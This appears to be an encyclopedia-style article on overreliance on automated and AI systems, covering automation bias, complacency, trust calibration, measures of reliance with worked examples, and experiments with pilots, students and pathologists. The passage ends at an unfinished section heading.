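# Overreliance on automated systems and qualification standards for their users

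## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on an automated system means accepting or acting on its output when that output is wrong, or failing to check the output when a check was warranted. Researchers first studied the problem among operators of industrial plants and aircraft, and now study it among doctors, drivers, soldiers and chatbot users. It affects safety because many organisations depend on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what a system does or who can stop it. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, describes such users as the last line of defence against a system's failures. Users who approve everything do not provide that defence, so one response is to set a qualification standard, a stated level of knowledge and performance that a person must demonstrate before using or overseeing a system.

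### Errors and tendencies

A radiologist who reads X-rays with software that marks suspected fractures overrelies on the software when she confirms a marked fracture that does not exist. She underrelies on it when she dismisses a correct mark. Her reliance is appropriate when she accepts the correct marks and rejects the false ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, takes its definition from earlier work, which requires that people be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice "and to act upon that discrimination". A radiologist who confirmed every mark during a week in which the software happened to make no mistakes would have a perfect record but would not meet this definition, because she would not have tried to tell correct marks from false ones.

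*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five experiments, defines the two standard terms for these errors. A commission error happens when somebody follows wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. The radiologist makes one if she orders a cast for a bone that the image shows is unbroken. An omission error happens when somebody misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the radiologist overlooks an unmarked fracture.

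Recent work on AI tends to count only commission errors. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often describe it in terms of commission. This focus suits chatbots, which normally answer whatever the user asks, but is a poor fit for alarms and screening tools, where the dangerous failure is often that the system gives no warning of a real problem.

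Two further terms refer to the tendencies behind such errors. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it, as when the radiologist sees an unbroken bone but decides she is wrong because the system marked a fracture. Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than its failures call for, as she does if months of accurate marks lead her to skim the unmarked images. Researchers long treated the two separately. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed both literatures and proposed a single model that explains them through attention. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that automation bias leads to omission as well as commission errors. Researchers therefore cannot identify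 the cause from the error alone. A radiologist who misses an unmarked fracture may never have looked at that part of the image, or may have looked and taken the missing mark as proof that nothing was there.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is usually unintentional. They distinguish it from overdependence, a long-term pattern in which people substitute a system for their own judgment and learning. Someone can depend heavily on a translation program for years and still catch its mistakes, while a first-time user can overrely on it within a minute.

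### Where the ideas come from

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is mainly about process plants such as chemical works and power stations. Designers of these plants tended to see human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. But they left operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and added the job of monitoring the automatic controls.

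Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder, because it was installed to decide faster than the operator and take more into account. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether a result looks acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the monitor has "an impossible task" if the designers installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate.

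The other half of her argument is that physical skills and knowledge fade when they are rarely used, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. He will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also considered making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because they would then stop trusting the system. Her objection is an early statement of a recurring problem in this subject, which is that a cure for overreliance can cause underreliance.

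Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, drawing on research on flight crews and simulated flight tasks. Airlines and regulators had promoted automated aids to reduce human error. According to Skitka, the research grew out of a suspicion that the aids would create new types of error and new opportunities for error rather than eliminate human error.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. They traced many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, if a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000 and an alarm sounds wrongly in 5% of the other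 hours, there will be about 50 false alarms for each true one, so an operator may reasonably learn to ignore the alarm.

Parasuraman and Riley's last category, abuse, concerns designers and managers. It means automating a function without properly considering the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. They held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, likewise discusses under-use and excessive reliance together, and notes that research had found both among human operators.

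### Three levels of cause

A November 2024 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), also considers people other than the operator. It uses "automation bias" broadly, to mean the whole tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and locates its causes at three levels.

- The user: a person's knowledge, experience and familiarity with the technology, and the degree of trust that the person places in the system and in himself or herself.
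- Technical design: how the system as a whole works, how its interface presents information and what feedback it gives.
- The organisation: the training, processes and policies that shape how people use the system.

Case studies illustrate all three levels: Tesla's driver-assistance features for the user, the contrasting cockpit philosophies of Airbus and Boeing for technical design, and two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, for the organisation. Each case also leads to a recommendation, which at the user level is to create and maintain qualification standards for user understanding. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the task itself can also contribute, through factors such as time pressure, workload and stress, but leave these outside their scope.

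The levels work better as a list of places to intervene than as a way of sorting accidents, because one case can belong to several levels. The brief's example of the UK Post Office shows this. A faulty accounting system, which involved no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to users who accepted the system's errors despite substantial contrary evidence and found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. They also quote a researcher who blames a gross failure of management. Both explanations can be true, and a case study cannot divide the blame between them exactly, which would require measuring what people do when a system is wrong.

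### Trust is not reliance

Many studies have instead measured what people feel. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help to achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They apply a general psychological model of behaviour, in which beliefs shape attitudes (here, trust), attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour (here, reliance) if circumstances allow.

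Trust and reliance do not always match. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. A clerk may distrust a program but follow it because the workload leaves no alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the motives other than trust that influence reliance. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot measure how often people accept wrong outputs, though it may help explain why they do.

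Trust still matters because people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. Trust should match what the system can do, and Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the fracture software is right on 98% of wrist images and 70% of spine images. A radiologist who trusts it equally on both may trust it the right amount on average, but she will still overrely on it for spine images.

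### Counting decisions

Since reliance is a behaviour, researchers measure it by counting decisions. The two basic rates are

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Both require somebody to know which outputs were wrong. In an experiment, the researcher knows because they chose or checked the cases. In a workplace, people may find out late or never, unless the organisation plants known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs to see whether the reviewer catches them.

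The omission error rate is the share of unflagged problems, meaning those the system failed to flag, that users also miss. Because people miss problems even without automation, Skitka gave the same unflagged events to people who had no automated aid and attributed the difference to the aid. Commission errors allow no such comparison, because people without the aid receive no wrong advice to follow.

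*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, points out that the basic rates do not show whether a person recognised correct advice as correct or merely held the same opinion already. The radiologist who confirms a false fracture may have deferred to the software or made the same mistake on her own. To separate these cases, researchers ask for a judgment before the advice appears and another afterwards. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of their 22 studies used this sequential method in at least part of the work. The method could understate everyday overreliance, because people who have already committed to an answer may resist advice more than people who see the advice first, as many do at work.

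When both judgments are recorded, researchers can count how often a person abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to measure automation bias among pathology experts and reports a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experimental study of how people judge their own competence, uses two ratios to cover both wrongly following advice and wrongly rejecting it. Each ratio includes only cases in which the first judgment and the advice disagreed and one of them was right.

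relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments corrected on right advice ÷ all wrong first judgments that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgments kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first judgments that met wrong advice

A person who can always tell whether the system is right scores 100% on both measures. Someone who always defers to the system scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

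Where the answer is a quantity, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, acceptance is a matter of degree. Researchers then often compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees a suggestion of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It measures influence, not error, because the pathologist scores 0.5 whether the true figure is 40% or 60%.

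The remaining measure compares the accuracy of the person and system working together with the accuracy of each working alone. If the pair outperforms both, each has supplied something the other lacked. If the pair outperforms only the person, the system has helped the person, but the person may have added nothing.

### One hundred cases

These measures can diverge. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer checks every answer, corrects 5 of the 10 errors and wrongly overrides 5 of the 90 correct answers. The final decisions are right in 90 cases (85 correct answers left alone and 5 corrected errors), the same number as without a reviewer. The reviewer accepted 85 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the agreement rate is 90%. The overreliance rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and the underreliance rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%.

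Now set this reviewer beside four others who work with the same system.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct outputs overridden (of 90) | Agreement | Final accuracy | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Catches every error but is too suspicious | 10 | 10 | 80% | 90% | 0% | 11.1% |
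| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Overrides only correct outputs | 0 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 100% | 11.1% |

Three of the five reviewers reach the same final accuracy of 90%, with overreliance rates of 0%, 50% and 100%. Three have an agreement rate of 90%, including the best and worst reviewers in the table. If a reviewer catches *c* errors and wrongly overrides *w* correct outputs, agreement is 100 − *c* − *w* and the number of correct final decisions is 90 + *c* − *w*. Accuracy stays at 90% whenever *c* equals *w*, because each error caught offsets one wrong override. Agreement depends only on how many outputs the reviewer overrode, not on which ones.

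Anyone who has both figures and knows that the system alone scores 90 can solve for *c* and *w*. This works only if catching an error always leads to the right answer, which is guaranteed for yes-or-no questions but not for most real work. The calculation also requires the system's true accuracy in daily use, which is the hard part to measure.

A 50% overreliance rate does not prove that the reviewer was careless. Someone who overrode ten outputs at random would on average catch one error and spoil nine correct answers, for a final accuracy of 82%. Our reviewer could clearly tell good outputs from bad ones to some extent. Whether the result is good enough depends on how much harm each error does, but accuracy gives all errors equal weight. If a wrongly accepted output means an untreated cancer and a wrongly rejected one means a second scan, the suspicious reviewer in the third row is far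 more useful than the one who accepts everything.

Suppose, finally, that the reviewer had written down a first judgment on each case before seeing the system's answer. On the 10 cases that the system got wrong, 8 first judgments were right; the reviewer kept 5 of them and gave up 3. On the other 90 cases, 20 first judgments were wrong, and the reviewer corrected 15. Relative self-reliance is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, and relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The reviewer alone would have scored 78%, so the system's advice made the reviewer considerably more accurate, but the two together were no more accurate than the system alone. Of the 5 system errors that the reviewer accepted, 3 resulted from the system's advice and 2 were mistakes that the reviewer had already made independently. Those 3 reversals are 37.5% of the correct first judgments that met wrong advice, but only 3% of all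 cases. Such rates can be compared across studies only if they use the same denominator.

Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance, and 20 of their 22 studies tested novices, which makes it harder to apply the results to trained professionals. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, add another difficulty because their outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe. A programmer may accept generated code that works but contains a security flaw, and simple rates that count each output as right or wrong don't capture this. When somebody follows a chatbot's advice about a marriage or a career, there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

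Reports of real harm avoid some of these problems but are less precise. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures, and counted a case as overreliance only when all three agreed. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as the use of AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents. The database omits errors that users caught and errors that nobody noticed, so it cannot be used to calculate an overreliance rate.

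## How trust in a system outgrows its reliability

Incident databases leave out errors that nobody noticed, and so does a user's own experience of a system. A bookkeeper whose software reads invoices and enters the amounts can judge it only by the mistakes she finds. If she checks less often, she finds fewer mistakes and the software appears to have improved, so her trust in it can rise while its reliability stays the same.

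### How the process runs

Trust often begins before a person has used the system. Lee and See note that a new user has little record of the system's performance but may have a clear statement of its purpose. In one experiment they review, operators who read a description of the automation's purpose started with high trust in it. Advertising and a manager's introduction also describe a system's purpose. Hearsay affects trust too. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in another experiment, gossip counteracted this effect when it made false alarms seem rarer than they were.

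Expecting a system to be perfect can also lead people to abandon it when they discover its flaws. Lee and See report that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines than when it starts low and improves. A system that performs well in its first weeks may therefore keep its users' trust after its reliability declines.

After a run of correct outputs, people check less. Suppose the bookkeeper's software makes ten errors every month, and she catches eight out of ten errors on the invoices she checks. In the first month she checks every invoice and finds about eight errors. By the sixth month she checks one invoice in five and finds one or two. The software has not changed, but the number of errors she knows about has fallen by 80%. She counts each error she misses as a success, which gives her a reason to check even less. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop, in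 which people may monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even if the automation occasionally fails.

The errors that users do see pull trust down, but with a delay. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how operators' trust changes. In its simplest form such an equation is

dT/dt = (P − T) ÷ τ

where T is trust, P is the performance that the operator observes, and τ is a time constant that differs between people and systems. Trust moves towards observed performance, quickly at first and then more slowly, and closes about 63% of the gap in a time τ. An equation of this type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Even an attentive operator will thus trust a system too much for a while after it gets worse, for example after a faulty update. If the operator has stopped checking,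 P does not fall when the true performance does, and trust may never catch up.

Distrust can also reinforce itself, because people seldom use a system they distrust and so get little evidence that might change their minds. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust could lead one operator to switch the automation on and come to trust it, while another works by hand and trusts it less and less. Trust is especially hard to recover when the automation carries out actions, such as controlling a pump, because the operator cannot watch it perform while doing the job manually. A system that only highlights possible targets on a screen is easier to judge, since people can see its suggestions without following them.

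### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a computer-based flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for system malfunctions. The software's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed high or low for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

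*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block, and each one moved the pointer on one of four gauges off its normal position. When the software caught a malfunction, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The constant software caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%), and the varying software alternated between these levels. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also asked them to focus on the two manual tasks.

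The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 later ones. After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability detected more than 80% of its failures, while detection in the constant group remained low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant group improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

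The level of reliability, by contrast, made no significant difference within the constant group. Participants whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block were about as poor at catching them as participants whose software missed two. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But the number of failures cannot explain the main result, because the varying group averaged 4.5 per block, between the two constant levels. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the main result from the idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view grows firmer if the device keeps behaving the same way.

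The set-up also reproduced the feedback loop described above. A missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds, and participants received feedback only when they responded correctly, so anyone who was not looking at the gauge had no sign that something had gone wrong.

The 1993 experiments support Parasuraman and Manzey's view that complacency comes from competition for attention. Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. When they had other tasks, they missed failures they were able to see because their attention was elsewhere. Lee and See report that later studies gave the same findings with highly experienced pilots and with faults less frequent than in these experiments.

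A questionnaire about attitudes is a poor way to identify who will miss failures. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of failures when the system's reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using, though they say this needs more investigation.

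### When a check is worth making

If attention is scarce, then checking everything may be a waste of it. A simple model shows when a check is worth making:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a bookkeeper needs 200 minutes to trace and correct a wrong payment, and that checking an invoice takes 4 minutes and finds 80% of errors. If 10% of the software's entries are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 200 = 16 minutes, well above the 4 minutes it takes. If 2% are wrong, it saves only 3.2 minutes and is not worth making. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (d × L), which is 2.5% in this example.

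The bookkeeper has to estimate the error rate. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* correct outputs in a row, she should expect an error rate of 1/(*n* + 2). This is 50% before she has seen any output and 8.3% after ten correct ones. After 38 it is 2.5%, at which point the benefit of a check equals its cost. After 39 it falls below 2.5%, so she stops checking.

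She has followed a sensible rule, but 39 outputs are not much evidence. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, so that a check would save 8 minutes and she should keep checking. Because her checks miss one error in five, only 4% of outputs will look wrong to her. The chance of seeing no error in 39 outputs is 0.96 to the power of 39, or about 20%. Roughly one in five users of this software would therefore stop checking after the 39th invoice. They would then collect no more evidence, so their estimate of the error rate should stay at 2.4%. But if they count every unchecked output as correct, their estimate falls to 0.5% by the 200th, and a check appears to save less than a minute.

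The rule is also short-sighted because it counts only the error a check might find in one invoice, and leaves out what the check shows about the software. Somebody with thousands of invoices still to process should keep checking a sample, even when no single check seems worth the time. A distrustful user can also stop gathering information too early. If the first output is wrong, the expected error rate rises to two in three, and a bookkeeper who then gives up on the software will never learn whether she was just unlucky.

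### Clustered errors and other people's losses

A user who knows the average error rate exactly can still check the wrong things. Suppose that 5% of the invoices are handwritten and the software gets 40% of these wrong but makes no mistakes on the rest. The average error rate is 2%, which is too low to justify checking a typical invoice. Yet checking a handwritten one saves 0.40 × 0.8 × 200 = 64 minutes on average. For 1,000 invoices, of which 50 are handwritten, the expected time lost is as follows.

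| What the bookkeeper checks | Minutes spent checking | Errors missed | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Every invoice | 4,000 | 4 | 800 | 4,800 |
| Handwritten invoices only | 200 | 4 | 800 | 1,000 |

Checking every invoice takes time, so a bookkeeper who considers only checking all of them or none will choose none. Checking only the handwritten ones catches just as many errors in a twentieth of the time. To do this, she needs what Lee and See call specificity, meaning that her trust matches the capabilities of particular functions, or changes with the situation, rather than reflecting the system as a whole.

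Some weaknesses of AI systems are hard to guess. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". Leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. Newer models may have different weaknesses. A user who assumes that an AI system fails at the same things as a person will check its answers to hard questions and accept its answers to easy ones, even though the errors may be in the easy ones.

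Even a reasonable user who estimates the error rate correctly can also go wrong when the loss falls on somebody else. Suppose the bookkeeper bears only 10 of the 200 minutes lost to an error, and her colleagues and the supplier bear the rest. At an error rate of 10%, a check takes her 4 minutes and saves her only 0.8, although it saves everyone together 16. She would have to expect errors in half of all entries before checking was worth her time. In the Post Office case, the sub-postmasters went to court over errors that other people had accepted.

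This limits what a test of users' knowledge can achieve. The bookkeeper might pass any test on the software's error rate and know that it is less accurate with handwriting, but still skip the check because she does not bear the consequences of the mistakes.

### What changes the terms

A heavy workload raises c because checking takes time from other work. If a backlog makes the bookkeeper's 4 minutes as valuable as 10 would normally be, the break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to 6.25%. Workload can also lower d, since a person doing several things at once is less likely to notice an error while looking at it. Workload does not change p or L, so a busy office carries out fewer checks even though it needs them as much as a quiet one does.

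Time pressure affects the same two terms, and it can rule out a full check if the decision is due before the check could finish. The user may skim the output instead. Suppose that skimming an invoice takes one minute and finds 30% of errors. At an error rate of 2%, skimming saves 1.2 minutes on average and is just worth doing, whereas the full check is not. Under the model, busy users of a fairly reliable system will therefore skim its output. A manager may mistake this for human oversight, but it lets 70% of the errors through. Delay can also do harm: a pilot who spends ten seconds verifying a collision warning may lose more by waiting than the check could save.

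Fluent output lowers the user's estimate of p without changing the real value. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, argues that people who lack expertise judge an answer by surface signals such as fluency and structure, and that polish can hide an error. Fluency would also reduce d, because the mistake leaves no visible trace, and raise c, because the user must check the original documents to find it. Stein adds that verifying an output can easily take longer than generating it. The paper is an opinion essay that credits three AI tools alongside its human author. It contains no experiment on fluency, so it offers a plausible mechanism but little evidence of how strong the effect is.

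Rare errors reduce the value of checking in two ways. They make p, the chance that an entry is wrong, small, and they lower d, the chance that a check catches an error, because of the limit on vigilance that Bainbridge described when there is seldom anything to notice. If the software improves until only 2% of its entries are wrong, and the monotony cuts the bookkeeper's detection rate from 80% to 50%, a check saves 2 minutes instead of the 3.2 that the lower error rate alone would imply. A more reliable system can thus have a less effective human monitor, who is more likely to miss each remaining error. The combined result may still be better than before, because there are fewer errors to catch. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that complacency could limit how well people cope with a total failure even if the automation had been between 99% and 100% reliable.

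Over a longer period, d may also fall because people lose skills they no longer practise. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes measuring this by testing people at intervals without the AI. Its results come from a simulation that assumes skill loss, so they don't show how quickly real users decline. If the bookkeeper's detection rate dropped from 80% to 40%, her break-even error rate would double to 5%, and she would have even less reason to practise.

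### Bias or a sensible saving of effort

Researchers disagree about whether people who miss a system's errors in this way are making a mistake. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The dispute is over whether the assumption is unjustified. Lee and See present an alternative view from the psychologist Neville Moray, who described a "eutactic" pattern of monitoring that balances the effort of looking against the probability of a failure. An operator who follows this pattern will miss some failures while still making the best use of their time. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency, and researchers would have to show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy required.

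The experiments on constant and varying reliability give some support to both sides. Participants had been told to focus on the manual tasks, so it was reasonable for them to look away from the gauges. Those whose software kept changing also had good reason to keep looking, since what they learned in one block did not hold in the next. But someone who weighs the benefits of watching against the drawbacks should watch software that misses seven of 16 malfunctions more closely than software that misses two, and the participants' detection rates did not show that they did. The constant-reliability group also gained no significant advantage in tracking from watching the gauges less. These results suggest a bias but do not prove one, because nobody can calculate how often the participants should have looked without a value for the harm of each missed malfunction.

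The two explanations call for different remedies. If users underestimate p, or do not know where errors cluster, better information or training might correct them. If they have judged the odds correctly and decided that checking is not worth their time, more knowledge will not change their behaviour. An organisation would then have to make checks easier or make the loss matter to the person who checks. Both explanations can apply to the same user, who may be using a sensible rule with a poor estimate. Experimenters can separate them by changing one term at a time. People who are sensibly saving effort should check more when the stakes rise or when a check becomes quicker, while people who have stopped doubting the system should change little.

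## What the experiments show

The earliest experiments on automation bias measured how often people followed a system's wrong output, not why. Showing how many of those errors the system caused requires a comparison with people working unaided, which several of the studies below did not include.

### Pilots and students

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the group's simulator trials, in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would also show an engine fire. When the warning system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut an engine down. Yet on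 a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. The result is slight evidence that overreliance is a bias rather than a sensible way to save effort, though answering to an experimenter probably puts less pressure on pilots than answering to an airline. A post hoc analysis did find a difference among pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord, but it cannot show whether the feeling changed their behaviour or whether careful pilots simply tend to feel that way.

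These trials did not show how pilots would have done without the automation. Other researchers came closer to showing this by giving some crews a paper checklist and others equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's state. Aviation Today reports that 25% of the pilots with the paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with the automatic equipment.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's NASA report, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.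 The researchers warned this half that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, or 41%, while students without the aid missed 0.18, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

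The 3% miss rate makes the unaided students look better than they were, because Skitka counted any button press on a silent event as noticing it, even if it was the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where the response had to be correct, the unaided students scored 82% and the aided students scored 94%. The aided students also did better overall.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid | Difference |
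|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right directive | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

Skitka reports the totals and the first two rows, and the third row is what remains. Each event that the aid handled correctly gained the students 0.127 correct responses on average, and each failure lost them 0.516. If these rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on a share of events equal to

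0.127 ÷ (0.127 + 0.516) = 0.20

or one event in five. The aid in the experiment failed on 12 in 100, so it was worth having despite the errors it caused.

A machine that only carried out the aid's directives would have scored 88, almost the same as the students who used the aid. The students made up for between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but responded wrongly to about five of its 88 correct directives.

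Excessive trust in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students underestimated its reliability. They thought it was about 81% reliable in announcing events, when the true figure was 94%. They similarly underestimated the reliability of its directives, yet followed most of the wrong ones. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. As far as Skitka could measure, the aided students did not put the effort they saved into something else. They followed the target no better than the unaided students and rated the work as equally difficult.

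Many workplaces rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested this safeguard with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The co-pilot in each pair helped watch the screen while solving multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. Because every participant had the aid, the experiment cannot show how many errors the aid caused.

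### Doctors who receive wrong advice

According to Rosbach and colleagues, the range of 6% to 11% given earlier for doctors who abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice comes from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. Most of the studies behind that range concerned either-or decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few involved reading images. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so if doctors working alone were wrong in 20% of cases, they would be wrong in about 25% of the same cases after wrong advice.

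The 7% rate of automation bias mentioned earlier comes from an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. A genetic test of a tumour needs enough tumour DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage of tumour cells, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. Direct DNA sequencing requires 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

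The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with predictions from a real image-recognition model, which was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The predictions reduced the average distance between the experts' estimates and the true values from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points on images without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 on images with it.

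At the 25% line, however, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good. In 67 of the 560 aided judgments, an expert crossed the line to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these moves corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. An estimate can get closer to the true figure and still end up on the wrong side of the line. Suppose the true figure is 26% and a pathologist first says 45%. If the AI suggests 20% and she settles on 24%, she has reduced her error from 19 points to two but now classes a usable sample as unusable.

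Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, although averages from so few cases are unreliable.

The study compared each expert's answers with and without the AI, but no group did the task twice without the AI, which weakens the 7% figure. Pathologists are known to differ widely on tumour percentages, and the same pathologist may well give 27% one week and 23% two weeks later. Some of the 38 harmful reversals would probably have happened without the AI.

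Most of the gap between the students' 65% rate of following wrong advice and the pathologists' 7% comes from different denominators. The 65% is a share of the wrong directives, whereas the 7% is a share of all aided judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. The students followed 3.92 wrong directives in 100 events, or about 4% of all events, so by this measure they did no worse than the experts. The comparison is still rough, because nobody recorded what the students would have done before each directive appeared.

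### Checking an AI's work for pay

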